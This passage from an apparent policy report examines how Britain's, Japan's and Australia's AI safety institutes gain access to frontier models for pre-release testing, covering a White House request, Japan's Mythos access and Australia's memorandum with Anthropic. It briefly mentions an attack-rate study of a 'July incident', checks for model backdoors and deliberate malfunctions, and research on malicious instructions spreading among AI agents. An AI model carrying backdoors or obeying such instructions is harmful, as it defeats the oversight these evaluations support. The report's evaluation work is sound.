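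Anthropic's announcement explains who could use the model, but not necessarily who could test it. Britain's institute had tested earlier models before the company sold them to anyone in Britain. Still, the announcement's reference to the US government suggests that officials already had a say in foreign access on 1 September, more than three weeks before anyone reported a request about British testers.

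The British government said very little. Jones quotes a Cabinet Office statement that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". That was probably true, since the institute and Anthropic were investigating the July incident together, but the statement didn't address the missing test.

In the same week, the institute tested Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September and rated as having "critical" cybersecurity capability. So Britain had not lost access to American models in general, or even to those most dangerous in the hands of hackers.

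### The request from the White House

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. It cited two unnamed sources, a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle.

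The official gave Politico two reasons (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. It also felt entitled to go first "because they're American companies", and the official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

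The security argument makes sense for a model that can find unknown software flaws, because a government would want to fix its own systems before more people could use the model to search for flaws. But following it means treating an allied government's testers as another possible source of leaks, and leaving British systems exposed while American agencies patch theirs.

The claim about a consistent policy is harder to reconcile with the record. The institute tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June, and it tested Astra in September. An American review could still have come first each time and finished early enough to leave Britain some time. The rule might then have existed all along and only recently begun to affect Britain. Or the official may have been presenting a recent decision as an established policy.

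*США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, adds a political motive. It cites President Trump's remark that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The British institute is a national body, so he may not have meant it. If he did, patching American systems would not remove his objection.

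An unnamed British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Stan reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. His acknowledgement and Anthropic's release announcement are the strongest public evidence that Britain missed a test. All the evidence that the White House asked for this comes from anonymous sources.

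The date of the White House's request is also unclear. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order in September led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Kommersant dates the decision to the end of September and also reports that Anthropic restricted the model afterwards. This sequence can't be right if the restriction began on 1 September. Either the White House made its request privately before the release, or Anthropic held the model back for some other reason and the request came later.

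### The reversal and the releases that followed

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give the British government early access for safety testing. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

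The Telegraph, as summarised by Butcher, reported that access returned after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. The restored access covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two companies Politico had mentioned. Because Google owns DeepMind, a rule based on American ownership could keep Britain from testing a model built partly in London.

Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Narayan's lobbying may therefore have worked partly because the administration was already becoming more interested in oversight.

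The institute's later work supports the Telegraph's story better than any official statement does. On 23 October, Järviniemi and colleagues published their study of the July incident, which included Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. They recorded an attack rate of 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, which requires at least about 290 runs. The study came out twelve days after the reversal became public. That is a short time for so many runs, the analysis and a joint discussion with Anthropic, so the researchers may have had the model before then.

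That study involved models already on sale, so it can't show whether testing before release had resumed. Anthropic's next release is better evidence. The company launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and two days later *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the system card section by section. One section of the card covers tests by the British institute. Since the card was out within two days of the launch, the institute almost certainly had the model before customers did. The section is in the alignment chapter, so it doesn't establish whether the institute also repeated its cyber tests.

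There is no equally clear evidence about OpenAI's next release after the reversal. The October study included GPT-6 Astra, but customers had been using that model since early September.

| Models | Developer | Release in 2026 | British test before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Tested in the week of release |
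| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Unclear |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | Almost certainly |

The evidence for the Opus 5.5 entry is weak. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but neither company had answered his request for confirmation. The article came out three days after the launch, and a request to withhold "new" models could have referred to models already launched or to later ones.

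### Who decides whether Britain sees a model

Anthropic's record of sharing models with the institute did not secure access to Mythos 5.1 once the company's home government wanted to go first.

As far as anyone has reported, the September request had no legal force and the companies could have refused it, but Anthropic had good reasons to comply. In June, all its customers had lost access to two of its products because of a letter from the same government. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk. RUSI argues that a company in that position has little leverage to refuse. Developers may also want to comply because being a trusted partner of the US government can help them win contracts.

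Britain's memorandum with Anthropic does not promise early access, so it offered no remedy. Even with a binding contract, Anthropic would have had to obey a US government order like the one in June. A contract might have helped against a request, however, because the company could have told the White House that it had already made a commitment to Britain.

Britain could not have gained much by putting pressure on Anthropic either, because the decision it needed to change was made in Washington. The science ministry buys services from the company and could have threatened to stop, but only ministers and diplomats had much chance of changing that decision, and they had to rely on persuasion. Japan also used diplomacy to reach Mythos. Most other countries have less to offer than Britain, which has close intelligence ties with the United States and what Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded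 government-backed AI body.

RUSI suggests a shared industry standard for who gets access to models and when. A developer could then refuse a political request by pointing to rules that its competitors also follow, instead of negotiating alone. That might work against informal pressure, but a standard, like a contract, could not override an export order.

Britain could also try to depend less on American models. RUSI notes that a group of companies, including BAE Systems and Thales UK, plans to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Such a model might give British users an alternative, but British companies and criminals would presumably keep using American models, and the institute would still need American permission to test them.

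An outsider might reasonably wonder whether Anthropic excluded the institute to punish it for its report on Mythos 5's attacks. The institute had published that report on 4 August, and four weeks later Anthropic left it out of testing the model's successor. That same week, OpenAI, whose model had done much better in the report, let the institute test Astra.

The rest of the evidence makes this unlikely. Anthropic confined Mythos 5.1 to American organisations generally, the reported White House request covered OpenAI too, and Anthropic kept working with the institute on the incident that had embarrassed it. The June ban had also made Mythos a special case, which could explain why Astra was treated differently. But the episode shows how a government's request could give an excuse to a developer that wanted to avoid a test.

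### What the delay cost

The interruption may have done little harm. The institute had Astra to work on and could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer from the day it went on sale. The version with fewer filters went to a small number of vetted American organisations, so few people could have misused it. METR had tested the model. Within two months the British institute had published results on Mythos 5.1 and was testing its successor. Allied governments often disagree about sharing sensitive technology, and this disagreement ended without a public quarrel.

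British ministers did not stay silent in exchange for the restored access, at least in public. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to give a speech in London warning that AI companies can't be left to regulate themselves. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already pledged to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards, while Trump argued that American developers should largely police themselves.

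The interruption is usually put at 17 days, the time between newspaper reports on 24 September and 11 October. Counted from the release of Mythos 5.1, it comes to 40 days. Anthropic replaced that model after 69 days, so if the institute did have to wait for the reversal, it lacked access for 58 per cent of the time that Mythos 5.1 was the newest model in its line.

Part of the loss was also permanent. In June the institute had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the model's public release, when Anthropic could still have fixed a fault before it affected any customers. Fable 5.1 went on general sale, including in Britain, without that check. A test in October can still reveal a weakness, but by then attackers have had weeks to find it. The American reviewers may have found whatever the British ones would have, but they have not published enough for an outsider to judge. Having several testers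 is useful because each misses different things.

Neither government has published a commitment that American developers may keep sharing models with Britain, and the White House could make the same request again before the next release. An institute can plan around a known delay, for example by preparing tests and reserving computing time. It's harder to keep a specialist team busy when access might disappear for reasons unrelated to its work.

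### The unpublished American framework

The review process that the administration discussed with developers in August could make such delays routine. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the process applies only to closed models, and it was unclear when, or whether, the White House would release the details. giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* cites four people familiar with the discussions for its account of the meeting. The exemption for open-weight models makes little difference to foreign institutes, which can download those models anyway.

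Without a published text, outsiders cannot check whether it gives foreign institutes a place, bars them until a review ends or does not mention them. The best clue is the official's explanation in September, which put partners after the United States. RUSI similarly complains that nobody outside the government can see the criteria for access under the June order.

Even a friendly version of this rule could end British testing before release. Suppose a developer hands over a model T days before it goes on sale, and the American review takes R days. If Britain has to wait for the review to finish, the time it gets before release is

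T − R

The June order sets T at 30 days. The British institute produced its first evaluation of Mythos in about a week, so it could repeat that work if the American review took no more than about 23 days. If the review took the full 30 days the order allows, Britain would have no time for an evaluation before the launch, unless the developer agreed to postpone it. This could happen without American officials refusing Britain anything.

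## Japan: information exchange with Anthropic and model access through diplomacy

Japan's AI safety institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, and Japan gained access to Claude Mythos in June 2026. The agreement does not seem to have led to the access, which came after the US Treasury secretary had told Japan's finance minister to expect it.

### Guides, standards and a testing tool

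The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024. Twelve ministries and agencies, including those for defence, health and farming, take part, along with five public research and technology bodies, according to its July overview (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). One of the five, the information-technology agency IPA, houses the secretariat. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under J-AISI's director oversees the projects.

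In its annual report, the Japan AI Safety Institute complains of hiring problems and layered governance, and calls itself "a virtual organization" whose members handle information under different rules. Those differences could deter developers, since a company will want to know exactly who can see an unreleased model before sharing it.

Most of J-AISI's output is guidance for businesses. By March 2026 it had published guides to evaluating AI systems, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), data quality, incident response and the job of a chief AI officer. Its staff also help run the government's AI guidelines for business and chair committees that draft Japanese versions of international AI standards.

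In September 2025, J-AISI released an open-source tool that companies can use to test their own AI systems. The tests follow J-AISI's evaluation guide, which covers ten areas, such as harmful output, fairness, privacy and robustness to unexpected inputs. A company can run them on any model it can query, so using the tool requires no agreement with a developer.

NEC and other contractors developed an automated testing tool that J-AISI published under its own name, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan from Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the institute. Japan's National Institute of Informatics made Japanese-language test data that J-AISI supplied to other countries.

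The Cabinet Office concluded that J-AISI lacked the research staff and resources to build its own tools or carry out evaluations, so it produced only guides for companies. J-AISI also did not check models for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer what users think, which the Cabinet Office attributed to a shortage of people and money. The Cabinet Office noted that other countries' institutes had their own test facilities and examined frontier models before release. J-AISI had taken part in joint tests with some of those institutes but still could not run such tests alone.

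### Private companies and conflicts of interest

J-AISI depends more visibly on domestic companies than on American developers. More than 30 organisations, most of them private, work in its groups on robotics, healthcare, data quality and certification. A separate task force advises on its testing tool. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) lists Microsoft, NEC, NTT, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks among the members and a private think tank, Mitsubishi Research Institute, as the secretariat. NEC did contract work on the tool, advises on its future and sells AI systems that customers might want to test with it.

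The task force's report treats both unsafe AI and "safe but inconvenient AI" as problems. It also suggests that companies could use test results as evidence of due diligence, for example in a legal dispute. Companies that plan to do this have a reason to prefer tests that their products pass. But companies also know which tests are useless in practice, and anyone can inspect the tool's code and questions for signs that the tests are too easy.

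The tool uses an AI model to judge answers, and the task force suggests comparing the judgements of several models to reduce the bias of any one of them. This would also help with independence if the judging model came from a company whose product was being tested.

J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings. An insurer doesn't build frontier models, so this is a milder conflict than a second job at Anthropic would be. But Sompo presumably buys AI systems, and J-AISI writes guidance for companies that use them. The overview that lists both jobs mentions no conflict-of-interest rules, and neither does the task force's report. IPA or the ministries may well have such rules, but these documents don't specify when Murakami or a member company would have to step aside.

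The institute is also meant to promote AI. In *AISIの活動紹介* (村上, 2026), slides from May 2026, Murakami says it aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The Cabinet Office uses the same phrase, but it also calls J-AISI a neutral third party that verifies AI's safety. J-AISI can fill both roles while it writes guides, but doing so would be harder if it had to publish a bad result about a product the government wanted companies to adopt.

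### The October 2025 memorandum

J-AISI signed its memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The full text does not appear to be public, but the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) gives a short summary. The two sides agree to exchange information and best practice on "methods for companies to evaluate capabilities, limitations, and risks of AI models", to discuss future developments in AI, and to support work on tools and benchmarks that several countries could use.

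Read literally, that leaves evaluation to companies. The summary does not mention access to any model, released or unreleased. Nor does it mention computing credits, testing time or J-AISI's freedom to publish what it learns. The full memorandum might cover some of these, but a promise of early access would have been an achievement for J-AISI, so it would be odd for the announcement to omit it.

Britain's memorandum with Anthropic doesn't promise early access either, so the wording alone doesn't show that Japan got a worse deal. But the British institute was getting models before release anyway, and there is no public evidence that J-AISI was.

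The Cabinet Office seems to expect more from the memorandum than the published summary includes. Under the office's April plan, J-AISI would test new products from companies that have signed such agreements, to see whether someone could misuse them to cause serious harm. The plan doesn't specify whether the tests would happen before release. If so, J-AISI will need Anthropic to agree to pre-release testing, which is not in the summary.

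On the day of the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. She thanked the company for working with J-AISI and for its help with government use of AI and with start-ups. She also said she hoped for further investment, such as a development base in Japan. Anthropic opened its first Asia-Pacific office, in Tokyo, the same week and quoted Amodei calling Japan "a vital hub for growing our business". As in Britain, the government that oversees the institute wants investment from a company the institute may one day test.

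### How Japan obtained Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and initially let only about 50 companies and organisations use it, because a tool that finds software flaws so well could also help attackers. Reports in mid-April that the US government was discussing cyber threats with Anthropic and financial institutions alarmed Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which drafted an emergency proposal. Masaaki Taira, who chairs the party's cybersecurity headquarters, described this in an Adnkronos interview, *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"*.

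The breakthrough came through finance ministers. On 12 May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told his Japanese counterpart, Satsuki Katayama, of plans to give the Japanese government and Japanese companies access to Anthropic's Mythos model within two weeks. Katayama disclosed this on 22 May, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026). The Nikkei newspaper had already reported that the country's three largest banks would be the first Japanese companies to get the model, according to *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (Bridge, 2026).

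Japan also talked to Anthropic directly. Michael Sellitto, the company's head of global affairs, met Taira in Tokyo on 15 May and said Anthropic hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's measures against cyberattacks, according to Taira's account in Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos*. By then Takaichi was calling the search for vulnerabilities a "race against time", according to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*.

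On 2 June, a week later than Bessent had indicated, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reports that Katayama said Japan was "very grateful".

It's hard to say who decided to give Japan access. Anthropic controlled the model and was expanding access in many countries at once, so Bessent may simply have passed on the company's plans. But he knew the approximate date three weeks ahead, which suggests that Washington was at least consulted. Ten days after Japan got access, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from Mythos 5, the next version. Neither J-AISI nor its memorandum appears in these accounts of the negotiations.

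### Using a model and evaluating it

Japan obtained Mythos to defend its own systems. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reports that the National Cybersecurity Office would work with companies to fix software. Fifteen sectors count as critical infrastructure, but the government did not disclose whether any companies outside finance had access.

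J-AISI had a supporting role in this work. Taira said that it and the National Cybersecurity Office would "thoroughly support" the financial regulator. *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* (Sakamaki, 2026) reports that in May the government adopted a package of cybersecurity measures called Project YATA-Shield at its first interagency meeting on AI-related cyber risks. The package includes "technical support" from J-AISI, according to the health ministry's slides, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* (厚生労働省). According to the slides, the advice to infrastructure operators drew on warnings from the British and American governments.

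None of this shows that J-AISI tested Mythos. It may have had an account, since "the Japanese government" could include a body housed in a public agency, but it does not appear to have published any results on the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had tested Mythos on hacking challenges and simulated network attacks, and it published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

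A bank uses Mythos to find and fix flaws in its own software. If the model finds 30, the bank can patch them, but it can't tell how good the model is at finding flaws because it doesn't know whether the software had 31 or 300. An evaluator would test the model on software with a known number of flaws, say 40. If the model found 30 of those, its detection rate would be 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 60 to 86 per cent. The evaluator could then repeat the test on the next model to see whether the rate had risen.

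A defender also doesn't need the deeper access that the British institute gets, with filters off and the model's full reasoning visible. An evaluator needs permission to publish, but a bank will usually want to keep its results secret because criminals could use a list of its flaws.

The two kinds of access overlap. Someone who spends months using Mythos on real banking software will learn things about the model's strengths that no artificial test would reveal, and J-AISI could collect that experience from the banks. But the banks are customers who want to keep the product, and they would choose what to report.

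Access to use a model may even make independent evaluation harder. J-AISI has no known early access to lose, so it has little reason of its own to soften a finding about Anthropic. But the finance ministry and the banks now have a lot to lose, and ministers might worry about the banks' access if J-AISI prepared a damaging report on an Anthropic model. There is no evidence that this has happened.

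### More staff and a duty to evaluate

The government had decided to enlarge J-AISI before Mythos appeared. In December 2025 an LDP committee called for it to grow from 30 people to 60 and be free to pay specialists more than civil servants earn. Takaichi then set a goal of 200 people, to match Britain. The Cabinet Office's roadmap has lower targets of 60 people in the fiscal year that began in April 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

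Part of the increase is to come from ministries, which the Cabinet Office asked to second 13 mid-level and junior officials for one or two years. Five would work on guidelines and certification for fields such as healthcare and finance, three on AI security and defence, three on administration, one on international liaison and one on surveys of how people use AI. None of these jobs clearly involves testing frontier models, for which J-AISI is recruiting researchers separately. Secondment avoids one risk of hiring from developers, because these officials will return to the civil service rather than to a company that J-AISI tests.

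Money seems to be less of a constraint than it was. In a supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, the government set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen J-AISI, about 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget. At the exchange rate the Cabinet Office uses, ¥8.8 billion is about £44 million, or two thirds of the British institute's budget for 2025/26. But the sum is one-off, and part of it pays another institute to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. For frontier models, it funds a study of how to evaluate them in advance, as a step towards a dedicated test facility.

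The revised AI Basic Plan, which the cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, gave J-AISI a clearer task. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) links the revision to the launch of Mythos. Under the Cabinet Office's final draft, J-AISI is to actively evaluate high-performance AI to prevent threats to national security, and to gather and assess information on models' cybersecurity performance. The government is to make sure that the results inform rules and guidelines.

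The plan's governance chapter gives J-AISI no right to obtain models and does not oblige developers to supply them. J-AISI therefore has an official duty to evaluate models that developers may decline to share with it. The plan also aims to avoid dependence on particular vendors or countries, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). As a user of AI, Japan can pursue that aim by buying from several suppliers or building its own models, but an evaluator can get an unreleased Anthropic model only from Anthropic.

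J-AISI has reorganised itself for the new task. In March 2026 its secretariat had six teams, including teams for frameworks, standards and technology. By July it had three, one of them called Evaluation and Research. In October it held its first joint technical workshop with the South Korean institute, which 30 people attended, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*.

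Some of the new testing capacity will come from its partners. On 14 October the communications research institute NICT, Preferred Networks and the cloud company Sakura Internet announced a platform that will automatically check generative AI with borderline questions. 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026) reports that they hope to start running it in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027. Preferred Networks develops language models itself, so here too a company would help build a test that its own products might face.

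By early December 2026 J-AISI had apparently not published a test of any frontier model before its release, and a legal duty on developers was still some way off. The government's expert panel on AI strategy met on 26 October, and a working group is to discuss amending the AI Act, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026). It is unclear whether that discussion will cover access to models. In November, iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported that Japan was asking American AI companies for early information on the software flaws their models find. This would help Japan patch its systems sooner, but the companies would still do the testing.

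### How much access a guidance body needs

There is a reasonable case for J-AISI to stick to guidance. Most Japanese companies use AI products that are on sale, and J-AISI can study those through an ordinary account. Britain tests frontier models with several times the staff and publishes many of the results, so a Japanese team of 60 might spend its time repeating British work less well. No foreign institute is likely to examine Japanese-language output as closely as J-AISI could. If J-AISI asked developers for nothing, it would also not depend on access they could withdraw.

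J-AISI says it wants to build an environment for third-party evaluation and use it to assess how people could misuse frontier models. The LDP committee went further, proposing that developers worldwide commission J-AISI to evaluate their models before release. This would create a new kind of dependence, because a developer that chooses its evaluator can choose a lenient one. The proposal does not specify who would pay.

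When Japan's banks and financial regulator needed to know how dangerous Mythos was, Japan's institute had only guidance to offer, and the evidence came from Anthropic and foreign governments. That worked because the British institute had access to the model and published quickly. When Britain missed out on Mythos 5.1 in September, so did the countries that relied on its findings. Britain's AI minister has since confirmed that the country will keep early access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, but nobody appears to have given Japan a similar assurance.

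J-AISI could start without new access by testing models already on sale in Japan, including those of companies in its own working groups, and publishing the scores by name. That would train its new staff and give Anthropic and other developers some evidence of how J-AISI handles a result that a company dislikes.

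## Australia: a new institute and a memorandum with Anthropic

The Australian government was still setting up its AI Safety Institute when it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026. Australia published the full text, whereas Japan has released only a summary of its own agreement. Officials also released some of the briefing papers behind the Australian memorandum under freedom-of-information law. The papers list what the government wanted from Anthropic, starting with investment.

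### The institute's first year

The government announced Australia's AI Safety Institute in November 2025. Dudley-Nicholson reports that it replaced an advisory body that was supposed to develop mandatory guardrails for AI. The institute has no power to police companies, though some supporters expected it to. Unions welcomed a body that could "hold developers accountable to Australian law", according to techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*. The institute's goals, according to its *About us* page, are to test new AI models and applications, support regulators and agencies, and shape how AI develops in Australia's interests.

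The institute was due to open in early 2026. In late May, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources still described it as "currently being established" in its *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which summarises an agreement with Britain.

Kate Conroy, a philosopher who previously led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, heads the institute. Weatherall reports that Conroy plans to cover frontier risks as well as harms that Australians, especially the most vulnerable, already face. That is a lot for a small team to cover. Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, said in a July 2026 speech (*AI Safety Forum*) that some of its staff have worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind.

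Charlton said the institute was "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI". Later in the speech he said, more modestly, that it was testing frontier models "with technical partners". He didn't name the models or the partners, or explain how much access they had. The institute's website lists two technical partners: the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber defence, and CSIRO, the national science agency. Charlton's claim could be true even if the institute had only ordinary accounts and no special access from any developer.

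The two research projects he described need little from developers, because researchers can probably do much of the work with models that anyone can buy or download. In one, the institute and the Gradient Institute, an Australian research group, are studying what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, such as one agent's errors or malicious instructions spreading through a network. CSIRO leads the other, on how people can oversee and check very capable AI systems.

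By early December 2026 the institute did not appear to have published a test of its own on any named model before release.

### Questions in the Senate

At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked why the institute would get so much less money than its British and Canadian counterparts, and why the government hadn't publicly announced Conroy's appointment. The lack of an announcement is a small matter, but outsiders can't judge whether an institute's head is independent if they don't know who it is.

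The industry minister, Tim Ayres, replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" and would get stronger over time, according to Dudley-Nicholson. He also defended its place in his department, noting that the British and Canadian institutes are inside ministries too. They are, but Britain's science ministry also courts the companies its institute tests, so the comparison shows that Australia's arrangement is normal without showing that it protects the institute.

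### The memorandum, clause by clause

Ayres and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026). The opening clauses set out shared aims, such as economic growth, scientific progress and better public services. In clause 1.3, Anthropic promises to respect Australia's laws and values in order to keep public support for investment. Nine clauses on areas of cooperation follow.

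Only clause 2.1 mentions the institute. It provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security institutions, including Australia's, to promote a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. The clause has no subject or main verb, so it doesn't specify who must provide what to whom. The only other clause under the safety heading, 2.2, is about Anthropic exploring ways to expand its presence in Australia and work with local researchers, including on AI safety.

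The next three clauses are about the economy and energy. Under 3.1, the two sides will use Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models, to study AI's effects on natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and finance. In 3.2, Anthropic recognises that Australia needs more energy supply, preferably from renewables with backup, and welcomes talks on planning it. In 3.3, it agrees to follow the government's expectations for data centres, which cover matters such as energy and water use.

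Clause 4.1 covers forecasts of the infrastructure that frontier AI will need in Australia and the region. Clause 5.1 covers support for start-ups, research and training. In clause 5.2, Anthropic intends to take steps towards giving local industry and researchers access to its infrastructure. Clause 5.3 covers finding uses for AI in the public service, which could make the government a bigger customer of the company.

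The firmest wording is about data centres, where Anthropic "will align" its operations with the government's expectations. Even this wording isn't binding, because the memorandum is a statement of intent "not intended to have legal effect". The closing paragraphs rule out preferential treatment for Anthropic, let Australia make similar deals with other companies, and allow the two sides to make separate arrangements later.

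The memorandum therefore does not promise the institute access to any model, released or unreleased. It also has no terms on computing power for tests, staff exchanges or the institute's right to publish.

### Anthropic's account of the same agreement

Anthropic (2026) announced the memorandum as an agreement on AI safety and research and called its commitment to work with the institute "central". The table compares the two texts.

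| Subject | Memorandum | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Information about models | "Technical exchanges" to promote shared understanding | Anthropic will share its findings on capabilities and risks |
| Joint safety and security evaluations | Not mentioned | Anthropic will take part |
| Early access to models | Not mentioned | Mentioned only in connection with other countries |
| Research with universities | Anthropic will explore opportunities | Anthropic will collaborate |
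| Credits for using Claude | General intention to provide access to infrastructure | A$3 million for four research institutions |
| Publication of test results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The two accounts differ most on joint evaluations. Only Anthropic's mentions them, but the accounts don't contradict each other, because the memorandum's "collaborations" could include them. The ministers' press release, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton, 2026), describes the institute's part as work with the company on "understanding cutting-edge AI capabilities". The omission of joint evaluations is odd, since ministers under pressure over a weak institute had good reason to advertise them.

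A joint evaluation is also different from an independent one. If Anthropic's engineers help design the tests and run the model, the institute may learn more than it could alone, because they know where the model is likely to fail. But the company would then have a say in what to test, and possibly in how to describe the results. Sharing findings has a similar limit, because the institute learns what Anthropic found but can't tell what Anthropic never looked for.

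Anthropic also wrote that the arrangement "mirrors" those it has with the American, British and Japanese institutes, where early access and information sharing had helped governments form an independent view of AI. Anthropic hasn't promised Australia early access, though a reader could easily infer from the comparison that Australia would get it. Britain's memorandum doesn't promise access either, but Anthropic gave Britain early access anyway and could do the same for Australia. There is no public evidence that Japan's institute had tested an Anthropic model before release.

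The A$3 million in credits goes to the Australian National University, Curtin University and two medical research institutes for work such as diagnosing rare diseases and teaching computing. None goes to the safety institute, so the credits do not give it a financial tie to a company it may test.

### Whether a separate agreement fills the gap

Officials expected more detailed agreements to follow. In a briefing for ministers, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources compared the memorandum to a "head agreement", under which departments and Anthropic would "possibly" negotiate the details of work on AI safety. No such safety agreement appears to be public.

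One of the released emails suggests that a confidentiality deed also existed, at least in draft. On 13 March 2026 Simon Writer, an acting deputy secretary, sent out updated documents with "Confidentiality Deed" in the subject line. The recipients probably included Anthropic, because he thanked them for a discussion the day before, when officials had met the company. Officials blacked out the recipients' names and withheld the deed.

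A confidentiality deed could be a step towards testing, since a developer would want one before showing anyone an unreleased model. It could also restrict publication. But it may have been meant only to protect the draft of the department's data-centre expectations, which the department had agreed to send Anthropic at the meeting on 12 March. It is unclear from the released papers whether anyone signed the deed.

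### Seeking investment and overseeing safety

The briefing was for Ayres and Charlton, who were to meet Amodei with the prime minister on the morning of the signing. Officials listed three aims under the heading "What we want": to encourage Anthropic's investment and operations in Australia, to mark the signing, and to stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society. Ministers were to tell Amodei that Australia was "a great place for Anthropic to invest", with plenty of renewable energy, land and talent. According to the briefing, the memorandum would help by "highlighting Australia as an attractive place to invest".

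The briefing's key messages mention safety only in a list of areas for further work, where it comes after investment. Yet an official who asked colleagues for material wrote that Amodei wanted to discuss safety and the risks ahead. Officials blacked out much of the briefing before its release, so it may contain more on safety than outsiders can see. Officials also consulted the institute while writing the briefing.

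The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) prepared a very similar briefing three weeks later for a meeting with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, with almost identical wording on investment. Officials expected Microsoft to announce A$10 billion to A$20 billion of investment, roughly 340 to 670 times the institute's four-year budget. The contact for the advice on Microsoft's memorandum was a manager for AI investment. Officials did not list the institute among the bodies consulted on it, although the memorandum includes work with the institute.

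The institute's findings could get in the way of the department's other work. If it found a serious fault in a new Claude model while the department was trying to persuade Anthropic to build a data centre, a manager might ask for another round of checks or suggest publishing after the announcement. Either request could delay the result without anyone ordering the institute to bury it.

The earlier calculation of when publishing pays also works for the department. As before, let the institute gain 10 from publishing (B) and value continued access at 200 (V). If publishing brings a 2 per cent chance of losing that access (p), the expected loss is 4, so the institute publishes. The department also has an investment to think about. If that is worth I and publishing raises the chance of losing it by r, then publishing pays for the department only if

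B > p × V + r × I

With I at 5,000, an r of just 0.2 per cent adds 10 to the expected loss, bringing the total to 14, and the department would rather not publish. Even a remote chance of losing such a large investment can outweigh the benefit of a frank report.

In reality, r may be close to zero. Companies choose data centre sites mainly for power, land and customers, and there is no sign that Anthropic or Microsoft has linked its plans to the institute's work. But the possibility that one might do so could still influence a cautious official.

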